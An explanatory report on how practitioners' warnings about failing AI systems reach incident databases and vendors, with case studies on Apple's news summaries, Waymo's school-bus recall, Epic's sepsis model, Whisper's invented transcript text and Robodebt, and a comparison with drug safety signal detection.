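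The AI Incident Database's editors work from what others have published. They have no investigators and can't demand a vendor's logs, prompts or version history. No outside body has to follow up on an entry or explain why it won't.

After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, official investigators published detailed findings. These and other public accounts helped the researcher Carl Macrae identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones as well as technical faults. Richards and colleagues point out that most incidents in the database have no such official reports. Investigating the doctor's scribe would require the audio, the transcript, the prompts and the hospital's template, and a newspaper story would rarely contain any of these.

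McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share their own incident records, but eight years later this has not happened as intended. McGregor blames the companies' reluctance mainly on liability, because a frank account of what went wrong could help someone sue. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, arguing that these reports are politically easier to collect than ones that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. That may be realistic, but it would leave out the doctor's allergy error. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, is broader and includes ordinary failures and adverse events.

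### How often anyone responds

Since early 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident, hoping that developers and deployers would explain what had gone wrong and how they would prevent a recurrence. Richards and colleagues tested whether they had done so. They downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and sorted the incidents by who had built the system, who had deployed it and who had been harmed. They then read all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents with a tagged response.

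Only 5.8% of the new incidents since tagging began had a response, and companies answered less often than this figure suggests. Of the 163 reports tagged as responses, five met the database's definition of a response, which is a public and official acknowledgement from an organisation allegedly responsible. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, lawmakers and others, or companies' statements to journalists. For example, when reporters asked about the sepsis program, a spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor it to their own practice.

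No developer or deployer seems to have submitted a response to the database, so someone else must have added even the five official ones. All five expressed an intention to improve, but none explained what the company had learned or would do differently. Companies may have responded to other incidents without anyone finding the response and adding it, so the 5.8% figure depends on the editors' records as well as on companies' behaviour.

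Richards and colleagues found no sign that companies were more likely to respond to an incident when they were publicly known to be responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a response.

The second comparison can mislead because about 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes. The people who made them didn't come forward, so the tagged responses came from others. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, the database recorded 21 responses as parents, the school, the police and lawmakers reacted. The first comparison rests on small numbers. A third of the 48 incidents is 16, and 45% would have been about 22, so the gap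 could be due to chance. The data do show that some easily identified companies didn't respond.

Pressure from an authority seems to matter more. In seven of the incidents that had a response, a large technology company had built and deployed the system that harmed its users. Authorities had held the company to account in three of these, partly under existing trade and data laws. Most of the other four drew only a statement or a temporary change, such as switching off a feature. Richards and colleagues also found no response from a large technology company when another business had deployed the company's language model, which is how many AI scribes are supplied.

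Richards and colleagues do not generalise from these figures to all AI failures. News organisations favour surprising or controversial events and cover some groups of victims more than others. Only a small fraction of the incidents reported in the news reach the database, and almost all of those come from English-language media. The number of reports attached to an incident also doesn't measure how much attention it received. One frequent submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles when these added nothing new or time ran out.

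The October 2026 rules define a response as any concrete action taken because of an incident, including action by a court, regulator or insurer. Later counts of responses may therefore look better even if companies behave no differently.

### What the databases do well

The databases preserve evidence that might otherwise disappear. The editors of the AI Incident Database save the full text of each source, so the account can survive if a newspaper deletes the article. This has made local reports from places such as Kosovo easier to find. The database had more than 400,000 users in 2025, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), but it runs on a tight budget and is looking for sponsors.

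Incident databases also let people compare failures that no one has seen together. A driver whose car hits a parked fire engine knows about one crash and may take the blame for it. The March 2025 data included 41 Tesla crashes, several of them into emergency vehicles. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one journalist noted that it was the third reported crash of this kind and asked why the company was allowed to sell the system. Similarly, a hospital can search for incidents involving a product, or others of its type, before signing a contract.

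Researchers also use the entries. MIT runs a tracker that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk and severity. Another research team has used 1,060 AIAAIC incidents to study what follows a failure. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* counts the database's entries by year, with a warning that the true number of incidents is probably higher. Like other voluntary reports, the entries can't show how often a given product fails.

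Lawmakers can draw on the entries as documented cases. McGregor says the database helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which led to work on international standards. It is harder to show that an entry has changed a law or a product. In the New Jersey case, one of the pupils and her mother met lawmakers directly, and the database recorded what followed.

### When to file, and what to expect

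A practitioner should consider filing a report when a failure is public but missing from the databases. For example, a teacher might read in a local paper that a school punished pupils because an AI detector had wrongly flagged their essays. The teacher should first search the databases for the event, the school and the product. If the event is there, the teacher can submit the article as a further source. If the same product has caused similar harm at another school, the editors may record the new case as a "variant", which lets readers see that the harm has recurred.

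If nothing about an incident is public, practitioners should first report it to their employer, the vendor and a safety organisation or regulator, because these bodies can look at confidential evidence. Going to a journalist about a near miss just to create a public source would rarely be worth the risks to the patient's privacy and the practitioner's job. A hospital or professional association can publish an anonymised account with less risk to any one person.

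After submitting a report, the practitioner can follow it in the AI Incident Database's public queue. The editors' rules set no deadline for a decision. The editors may create a new incident, add the source to an existing incident, classify the submission as an issue, or reject it. They do not investigate the failure or ask the company for a reply.

An accepted incident gets a number and a permanent page, which the practitioner can cite in a support ticket, a complaint to a regulator or a letter from a professional body. If the vendor later publishes a correction or a regulator acts, the practitioner can submit a document showing this, which the editors can add to the entry as a response.

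## How often warnings change a deployed system

No one can say what share of practitioners' warnings lead to a change in a deployed system, because there is no count of the warnings or of the changes they caused. Most failures are never reported, and most reports are kept in hospital incident systems, vendors' support queues and developers' feedback stores that outsiders can't read. Even a public investigation can withhold the number of incidents. When the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, examined driverless cars that passed stopped school buses, it marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

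Changes are just as hard to count. A vendor can rewrite a prompt without telling its customers, so a doctor who reports that an AI scribe drops the word "no" can't tell whether the report led to the fix. When a company announces a change, it has often already heard the same complaint from several sources, which makes the change hard to trace to any one warning. Medicines regulators publish some figures on the outcomes of the safety signals they examine, but no regulator seems to do this for AI.

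### What follows a public incident

The closest thing to a measure of how often warnings change a deployed system covers incidents that became public. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded what happened after each of the 1,060 complete entries that the AIAAIC repository had received before December 2024. They read 200 entries closely to list the possible responses, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to search the summaries and linked articles for each type of response.

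| What followed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement from those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| An investigation | 357 | 34% |
| A lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content, or a product recall | 121 | 11% |
| A fine, prosecution or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| A change to the system's design or development | 112 | 11% |
| A change to a law or an organisation's policy | 79 | 7% |
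| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

One incident can appear in several rows. About 28% of incidents led to at least one of four changes: a new design, a removal or recall, a withdrawal, or a new law or policy. The statements in the first row include denials. After a crash, for example, Tesla published vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. AI companies made a statement in 489 cases and changed a design in 109. Richards and colleagues found only five official acknowledgements in the AI Incident Database.

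A doctor can't use these shares to judge what a report is likely to achieve. AIAAIC draws mainly on the press, so every incident in the sample had already attracted more attention than an ordinary support ticket. That probably makes the figures too high for private warnings. But a company that repaired a fault without announcing it would appear to have done nothing, which makes the figures too low. Xiao and colleagues also counted incidents rather than reports, and their list of people who respond has no separate category for practitioners. An entry might have begun with a nurse's warning, a customer's complaint or a journalist's own test.

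The coding adds some error. The language model's labels matched those of human coders for 87% of decisions about actions and 79% of decisions about who had acted. Mistakes matter most for the rarest outcomes. Only 47 incidents appear to have led to a withdrawal, so a few dozen wrong labels could nearly double that figure or remove most of it. The same number of mistakes would change the 51% figure for public statements much less.

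Seeing how a warning leads to a change requires looking at individual cases. The five below are unusually well documented, and most drew wide publicity. They can suggest what helps a warning succeed, but the share that ended in a repair cannot be used to estimate how often warnings in general lead to one.

### Apple's summaries of the news

In December 2024 Apple introduced a feature in Britain that used AI to condense several phone notifications into one. Within days it produced a summary, shown under the BBC's name, with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained directly to Apple, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The BBC's evidence was a screenshot and its own published story, which anyone could compare.

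Willison mentions in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* that the journalist Ken Schwencke had already caught the feature turning a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". Schwencke posted the example in November, about three weeks before the BBC complained, and Apple made no public change in response.

After the BBC complained, Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, called on Apple to remove the feature, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple faces pressure to drop AI news summaries after false headline*. The errors continued, and in early January one alert named the winner of a darts final before the match had begun. A few days later Apple promised clearer labels on the summaries. On 16 January 2025, about five weeks after the complaint, Apple said it would suspend summaries for news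 and entertainment apps. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* quotes a statement in which the company said it was "working on improvements".

The suspension stopped the false headlines but didn't fix the model that wrote them. Later in 2025, after a pause of several months, Apple brought the news summaries back as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. The BBC's complaint probably had more effect than Schwencke's post because it came from a large publisher whose name was on the false headline. But Apple has not explained its decision, and the further errors in January may have mattered as much.

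### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of it from the press and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) listed one media report and no complaints. But NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably occurred, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

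The news from Atlanta led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras, which showed repeated violations by Waymo vehicles. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an officer in the district's police department said that none of the bus drivers had reported a Waymo. The cameras record more than 7,000 illegal passes a year by vehicles of all kinds, or about 40 every school day, so one more car would hardly have stood out to a driver who was watching the children.

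Austin ISD first contacted Waymo in late October, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025). On 20 November the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listing 19 school bus violations. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets while students were travelling to and from school until it had fixed the problem. Four days later an NHTSA official, Topka (2025), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply. Waymo refused to suspend service during those hours, but it had already changed the software.

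In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a 20 August software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. A car waiting behind or opposite a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo says its engineers found this in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October it decided to issue an urgent update, which it installed between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles.

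The district was not solely responsible for the update. Waymo's chronology begins with an event that its own monitoring detected, and NHTSA was already investigating before the district made contact. The list of 19 violations and NHTSA's questions about it came after the update but before Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, so they are more likely to have influenced that decision.

Whether the repair worked is less clear. The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. But the last of the 19 happened on 14 November, if Hoodline's dates are right, and some cars didn't get the update until the 17th. Those five violations show that Waymo's reassurance was premature, but not that the update failed.

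Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the total had reached 24. At least one of the new cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an early account by the federal accident investigators, reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Changing the software so that it no longer tried to avoid blocking the bus would not have prevented this.

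In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The problem had lasted only about two months before the update, and the period since then is much longer, so the later incidents do not necessarily mean the repair failed. The Austin figures suggest that the update partly worked. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week before the middle of November and five in total over the following two months, which included the Christmas holidays. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March.

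Waymo also said in December 2025 that the update made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). People do badly at this, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Testing the claim would require knowing how often Waymos and other cars meet a stopped school bus, which the district's count of violations doesn't include.

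### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's medical school published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, where other customers could read the results. Their own hospital used the model, and they tested it on records from tens of thousands of admissions there. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model had missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and frequently raised false alarms.

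Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. One of the researchers accepted that the company's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms, but said it relied on billing codes, which were too imprecise to be useful to doctors (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A vendor can defend almost any model this way if the vendor and customer haven't agreed beforehand on how to judge the model.

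Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan paper. The new version uses a different statistical method and a definition of sepsis common among researchers, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. The paper was one of several pressures on Epic. Other hospitals had also found that the original performed poorly, and the health news site STAT had investigated it. In September 2022 the FDA published guidance under which software that warns of sepsis would probably count as a medical device, but that was too late to have prompted the redesign.

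The new model predicts sepsis better than the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions side by side on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They measured how often each version gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, with 50% being no better than chance. The original did so between 65% and 84% of the time, depending on the health system, and the new version between 82% and 92%.

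False alarms remain common. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. At Michigan, where the warning came from, seven of every eight flagged patients still didn't have sepsis.

Many hospitals have not switched to the improved version. In May 2025, 125 healthcare organisations were using the original model and 78 the new one, according to Epic figures reported in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). By August, 95 organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 were still on the old one, nearly three years after its replacement came out. To switch, Dutta's hospital group had to match the model's inputs to its records, train it on about 250,000 visits and run it for months without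 showing doctors the scores. Hospitals that haven't done this may still be using the model that the 2021 study criticised.

### Invented sentences in transcripts

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that is free to download and that companies have built into many products, including medical scribe software. In 2023 Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and other researchers ran about 13,000 short recordings through OpenAI's paid version. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence. Long pauses seemed to make the errors more likely, so people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, fared slightly worse than other speakers.

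The team warned OpenAI and the public through a paper published in early 2024. When they repeated some of the tests in late 2023, they found less invented text, which suggests that OpenAI had already improved the service. The improvement can't be attributed to the researchers, because OpenAI had known in general terms that Whisper could invent text and had said so when it released the model.

The wider public heard about the problem in October 2024, when the Associated Press reported that over 30,000 clinicians were using a scribe based on Whisper. The scribe's vendor, Nabla, deleted the audio, so doctors could not check a suspicious sentence against the recording. Nabla said it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it used such feedback in its updates. In March 2025, OpenAI released new transcription models that it said invent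 less text.

The repair has no single date. A customer of OpenAI's paid service may have received several improvements without noticing, but a clinic whose vendor downloaded Whisper in 2022 could still be running the original, because OpenAI can't recall or update a copy on someone else's computer. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to improve its transcription whether or not anyone complained, since rival services in Koenecke's comparison did not invent text in this way.

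### A scheme that staff could not stop

In February 2017, when Australia's Robodebt scheme was already in the news for wrongly pursuing people, the compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned the head of the department that income averaging was producing false debts. The national ombudsman investigated and in April recommended fairer treatment and clearer letters, but didn't rule on whether the averaging was lawful.

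The department changed some of its letters and procedures but kept averaging incomes. Lawyers at another department, Social Services, had doubted as early as 2014 that this was legal. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, who had both received debts calculated this way, took the government to court with help from legal aid lawyers. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, days before it conceded Amato's case, and in 2020 promised to refund about A$721 million. It has not gone back to relying on averaging alone. It stopped 33 months after Taylor's letter, apparently because it risked losing in court.

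Taylor's account was still useful to the Royal Commission as evidence that senior officials could have known about the fault in early 2017. But such evidence is little help to a practitioner who hopes to protect people while a system is running.

### What helped

Five features might explain why some of these warnings had more effect than others. The table shows which were present.

| Case | Evidence people could count | Institution behind the warning | Regulator that could force a change | Publicity | Cheap to change | Time from warning to change |
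|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's summaries | No, a few screenshots | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 weeks |
| Waymo and school buses | Yes, on video | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 to 2 weeks, but work had already begun |
| Epic's sepsis model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 17 months |
| Whisper | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only in OpenAI's own service | Unclear |
| Robodebt | Examples, no full count | No | No | Yes | No | 33 months |

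All of these cases received publicity, so they can't show how much difference it makes. This is partly a result of how the comparison was designed, since a warning that never reached the press would be unlikely to leave enough documents to study. Publicity was clearly not enough to stop Robodebt.

The timing best fits how much work or lost revenue each change involved. Apple could switch off one category of summaries and keep selling phones. Waymo owns its whole fleet and could update it in 12 days. Epic had to build a new model, and its customers then had to train it. The technical change to Robodebt was trivial, but the government had counted on the money the debts would bring in. A practitioner can therefore start by asking for a small change. The hospital with the faulty scribe might ask its vendor to highlight every allergy line for checking, which could take only days, while the vendor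 looks for why the "no" disappears.

A quick response doesn't seem to require countable evidence. A single false headline was enough for the BBC because comparing it with the article made the error undeniable. Counts matter more when the company can call the failure a rare exception, or when everyone accepts that the product makes some mistakes but disagrees about how many. The Michigan researchers could not have made their case with three missed patients. Counts also let people check a repair, as the Austin district did by continuing to record violations after the update.

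Institutions backed all four of the warnings that preceded a change in the product, whereas Taylor wrote alone. This may be the most useful difference for practitioners because they can often act on it, for example by asking a hospital's safety department to send the complaint. But the pattern is weak evidence that backing made the difference, because Robodebt differed from the other cases in many other ways. Most importantly, the organisation that ran the scheme had chosen to keep it despite the warnings, and it might have refused a union's letter too.

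Only Waymo faced a regulator with the power to order a recall of the product. NHTSA probably made the company more willing to file one, but it may have contributed more afterward. Because the repair was a formal recall, Waymo had to publish the cause and the dates, and NHTSA could ask a year later whether the repair had worked. Nobody had that role for Apple's summaries or Whisper. Independent researchers checked Epic's model, and their results came out more than three years after the new version. Recalls of AI medical devices leave a similar public record, though it rarely shows whether a clinician's report led to the recall.

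### How warnings are lost along the way

A calculation with invented numbers shows how few warnings might lead to a change. Suppose an AI product fails 1,000 times. Practitioners notice 30% of the failures (300) and report 10% of those (30). Half of the reports (15) reach someone who can act, and a fifth of those (3) lead to a change.

| Stage | Share that continues | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | | 1,000 |
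| Noticed | 30% | 300 |
| Reported | 10% | 30 |
| Reach someone able to act | 50% | 15 |
| Lead to a change | 20% | 3 |

Only 0.3% of the failures lead to a change, although no single stage looks hopeless. Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of changes, from three per 1,000 failures to six. But some stages have more room to improve than others. Perfect forwarding of reports would only double the number of changes. If practitioners reported every failure they noticed, it would rise tenfold, to 30, unless the people who receive the reports couldn't cope with ten times as many. In that case, the shares at the later stages would fall and cancel some of the gain.

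The calculation applies only if each failure needs its own repair. But one fault can cause all 1,000 failures, and then a single successful report could end them all. If each failure has an independent 0.3% chance of leading to the repair, the fault has about a 95% chance of being repaired. If ten different faults caused 100 failures each, every fault would have about a 26% chance of repair, and the vendor would probably fix two or three of the ten. With 1,000 unrelated faults, 997 would remain.

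This is a reason to report a common error even if any single report is likely to fail. But the reports' chances of success are unlikely to be independent. A vendor that has dismissed one complaint about a lost "no" as a mumbled answer may dismiss the next 20 for the same reason, which would make the 95% figure far too high.

The calculations also leave out time and harm. If each failure has a 0.3% chance of leading to a repair, about 333 failures would happen on average before one did, and some of those could injure patients. The calculations also don't account for repairs that only partly work, as in Austin, or that reach only some users, as with Epic's model. Nor do they include problems that developers find themselves. Waymo's engineers were already studying the rise in school bus violations when the district first contacted them, and a scribe vendor that searched its stored drafts after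 one doctor's report could find hundreds of similar errors that nobody had noticed.

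## How drug safety monitoring turns reports into action

Medicines regulators count the reports they receive, the suspected safety problems they investigate and many of the changes that follow. This makes it easier to trace what happens to a warning about a drug than to a warning about almost any other product.

Governments built drug safety monitoring systems after the thalidomide disaster. The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies. No authority was collecting doctors' reports of suspected drug harms, so the pattern emerged only because a few doctors pursued it themselves. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned the company in November 1961, and it withdrew the drug in Germany within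 two weeks. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, described similar malformations in a letter to *The Lancet* that December and asked whether other readers had seen them.

Several countries then set up national schemes to collect such suspicions. Britain created its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 as an early warning system, according to Trust the Evidence's *The System for Reporting Adverse Drug Reactions should come with a Warning*. In 1968 ten countries began pooling their reports through the World Health Organization (WHO).

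Trials before approval can't replace these schemes. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* (Singh and Loke, 2012) explains that trials are short, fairly small and often exclude the patients most at risk. If a reaction affects one user in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of having no cases.

### The path of one report

In a hypothetical case, a patient starts taking drug X for high blood pressure and develops jaundice three weeks later. The doctor diagnoses hepatitis (inflammation of the liver), suspects that the drug caused it, stops the treatment and sends a report to the national authority.

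A valid report needs only four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The patient counts as identifiable if the report gives their age or initials. If an element is missing, the authority or company that received the report tries to obtain it.

Staff or software then translate the doctor's words into standard codes. Regulators in many countries use the same medical dictionary, MedDRA, so "inflamed liver" in one report and "hepatitis" in another can be filed under one term. *Real-world safety comparison between cenobamate and lacosamide* explains that the FDA codes every event this way, so analysts can group related terms into broader classes. Drug names must be standardized too, because a doctor may write a brand name, a generic name or a misspelling of either. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recoded 84,358 product and substance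 names in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), which covers the EU's database of suspected drug reactions.

The next check is for duplicates. The doctor, the patient and the manufacturer may all report the same case of hepatitis, and an analyst who counted it three times would see a pattern that doesn't exist. EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025 and created 106,666 merged records. One case can also produce several legitimate reports as new details arrive. EudraVigilance processed 1,765,581 reports about marketed medicines that year, covering about 1.13 million cases.

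An assessor also considers whether the drug caused the reaction. The jaundice began after the treatment did, as it would if the drug were the cause. If it cleared up once the patient stopped taking the drug, assessors call this a positive *dechallenge*. If it came back when the patient took the drug again, that is a positive *rechallenge*, which is stronger evidence but often too dangerous to seek on purpose. The assessor also looks for other explanations, such as a virus, alcohol or a second medicine. The assessor may then classify the link as "probable" or "possible", for example, but a single case is seldom enough to establish the cause.

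The report then joins a larger pool. In Spain, it would go from the national system, which includes 17 regional centres, to EudraVigilance and finally to VigiBase, the WHO's global database (Montané and Santesmases, 2023, *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*). If ten countries each have two reports of hepatitis with drug X, each country may attach little importance to its own two, but someone searching the pool will find all 20.

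### How analysts find a signal

Analysts search the pooled reports for *signals*, meaning information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm strongly enough to justify checking. An assessor can read every case for a drug with few reports, but large databases also need statistics. EMA's *GVP Module IX* describes the agency as combining the two methods. In 2025 the agency's software produced 14,555 screening reports on 2,799 active substances, some monthly and others every three or six months.

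The usual statistical method, disproportionality analysis, compares shares of reports. Suppose that a small database holds 200 reports about drug X and 5,000 about all other drugs:

| | Hepatitis | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 50 | d = 4,950 | 5,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides hepatitis's share of the reports about drug X by its share of the reports about other drugs:

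PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (50/5,000) = 0.10 / 0.01 = 10

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds, the number of hepatitis reports for each report of something else:

ROR = ad/bc = (20 × 4,950) / (180 × 50) = 99,000 / 9,000 = 11

The two results are close whenever the event makes up a small share of the reports in both rows.

Analysts then need a threshold. One common rule requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. Drug X passes easily, with a chi-squared above 100. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) used a different test, which requires the lower end of the PRR's 95% confidence interval to be 1 or more. Drug X also passes this test, with an interval of about 6 to 16.

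Rules like these guard against high ratios that arise by chance when there are few reports. If the database held two reports about a drug and one mentioned hepatitis, the PRR would be 50, although a single coincidence could explain it. Some regulators and companies use another measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean, which pulls ratios based on very few reports back towards 1. Insani and colleagues set its threshold at 2.5.

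### Why a high ratio doesn't measure risk

A PRR compares reports, so a PRR of 10 doesn't mean that drug X makes hepatitis ten times as likely. Published studies can blur this distinction. *Fatal outcome related to drug reaction with eosinophilia and systemic symptoms*, for example, describes a ratio above 2 as meaning that the combination of drug and event is "2-fold more likely" than others, which is true of the reports but not necessarily of patients.

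The calculation includes no count of users. The 20 cases could have come from 2,000 patients, which would be alarming, or from two million, which might be fewer than expected without the drug. The ratio can also change when the drug's safety doesn't, as these invented variations show:

| What happens | Hepatitis reports, drug X | Hepatitis reports, other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 of 200 | 50 of 5,000 | 10 |
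| News stories link drug X to hepatitis and prompt 20 more reports of it | 40 of 220 | 50 of 5,000 | 18 |
| News stories link drug X to headaches and prompt 1,800 reports of those | 20 of 2,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 1 |
| A lawsuit over another drug prompts 450 reports of hepatitis | 20 of 200 | 500 of 5,450 | 1.1 |

The last two changes would hide a real problem. Pharmacovigilance specialists call the effect in the bottom row *masking*.

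Confounding is harder to detect. If doctors prescribe a drug mainly to people who drink heavily, it will attract many reports of liver disease even if it doesn't harm the liver. The same can happen if patients often take the drug with another medicine that does harm the liver.

*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of false alarms. Reports suggested that statins, which lower cholesterol, might cause the fatal nerve disease ALS, but an FDA investigation and later studies of patients found no increased risk. Reports also linked a group of diabetes drugs, the SGLT2 inhibitors, to sudden kidney injury, but later research suggested that the drugs may protect against it. All four authors want clearer limits on which unconfirmed signals researchers publish. They work for the drug company Takeda, which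 has an interest in fewer public alarms, but the statin example doesn't depend on Takeda's judgement.

Analysts can test a high ratio by looking for it in another country's database, where publicity and prescribing habits differ. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* recommends this but notes that only one of the nine database studies it reviewed had done so.

### Expert review

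A statistical alert only starts the investigation. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes six steps in the EU process: detection, validation, confirmation, prioritisation, assessment and a recommendation for action. For medicines the EU authorises centrally, EMA staff first check whether the evidence is worth pursuing. A member of the EU's drug safety committee must then confirm the signal before the whole committee assesses it. For medicines that countries authorise themselves, national authorities handle the early steps and often divide the substances among themselves.

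Reviewers ask whether the drug could plausibly cause the harm, whether similar drugs cause it, and what trials, animal tests and studies of patient records show. When case reports linked the arthritis drugs adalimumab and infliximab to brain tumours, reviewers doubted the link because the drugs' molecules are probably too large to pass from the blood into the brain.

Insani and colleagues compared signals that led to updated product information with signals that the committee closed without action. Of the 20 signals supported by three or more types of evidence, 18 (90%) led to an update, compared with 55% of the rest. Updates followed 73% of signals with a plausible mechanism and 39% of those without one. They were also more likely for serious reactions and for drugs no more than five years old.

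A high reporting ratio made no clear difference to whether a signal led to an update. The committee updated the product information for 56% of the signals with disproportionate reporting and 60% of those without it. The ratio may have helped bring some signals to the committee, but the experts couldn't use it to tell which ones were real. Case reports still mattered, because they were the only type of evidence for 43% of the signals that led to an update.

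### From a label change to withdrawal

The mildest response to a safety report is to keep monitoring the drug. The most common action is to change the product information, the official text for doctors and patients. In 2025 the EU committee recommended this for the cancer drug afatinib because it can make eyelashes grow. Regulators can also require blood tests, restrict who may take a drug, or order the company to run a study. When the committee reviewed a known risk of the antipsychotic clozapine, a dangerous fall in white blood cells, it recommended both new product information and a letter to health professionals. After reports that older people had needed hospital treatment following a live chikungunya vaccine, the European Commission triggered a full review.

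Regulators withdraw a drug only as a last resort. Montané and Santesmases studied 92 safety alerts that the Spanish medicines agency published between 2013 and 2019. Eight (8.7%) led to a drug leaving the market, while 44.6% led to a change in the product information. Reports from health professionals and patients were the most common trigger, prompting 32.6% of the alerts.

Even a simple label change can take a year. In early 2020, the FDA listed a possible link between sugammadex, a drug that reverses muscle relaxants after surgery, and spasm of the heart's arteries. The FDA's *January - March 2020* list records that the label was updated to mention coronary spasm in January 2021.

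### How often signals lead to action

Three sets of figures show what happened to signals after regulators took them up.

| Signals | Total | With a known outcome | Led to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU committee, 2012–2016 | 300 | 172 analysed | 101 (59%), all updates to product information |
| FDA, 2008–2019 | 603 | 413 | 322 (78%), nearly all including label changes |
| EU committee, 2025 | 60 | 38 | 26 (68%), all updates to product information |

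The 59% comes from Insani and colleagues, who excluded 128 of the 300 signals. Of those, 94 had moved into other regulatory procedures, 20 had led to other kinds of action, and the rest were unfinished or lacked a full assessment. Counting the 20, at least 40% of the 300 signals led to action. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 94 must also have led to action.

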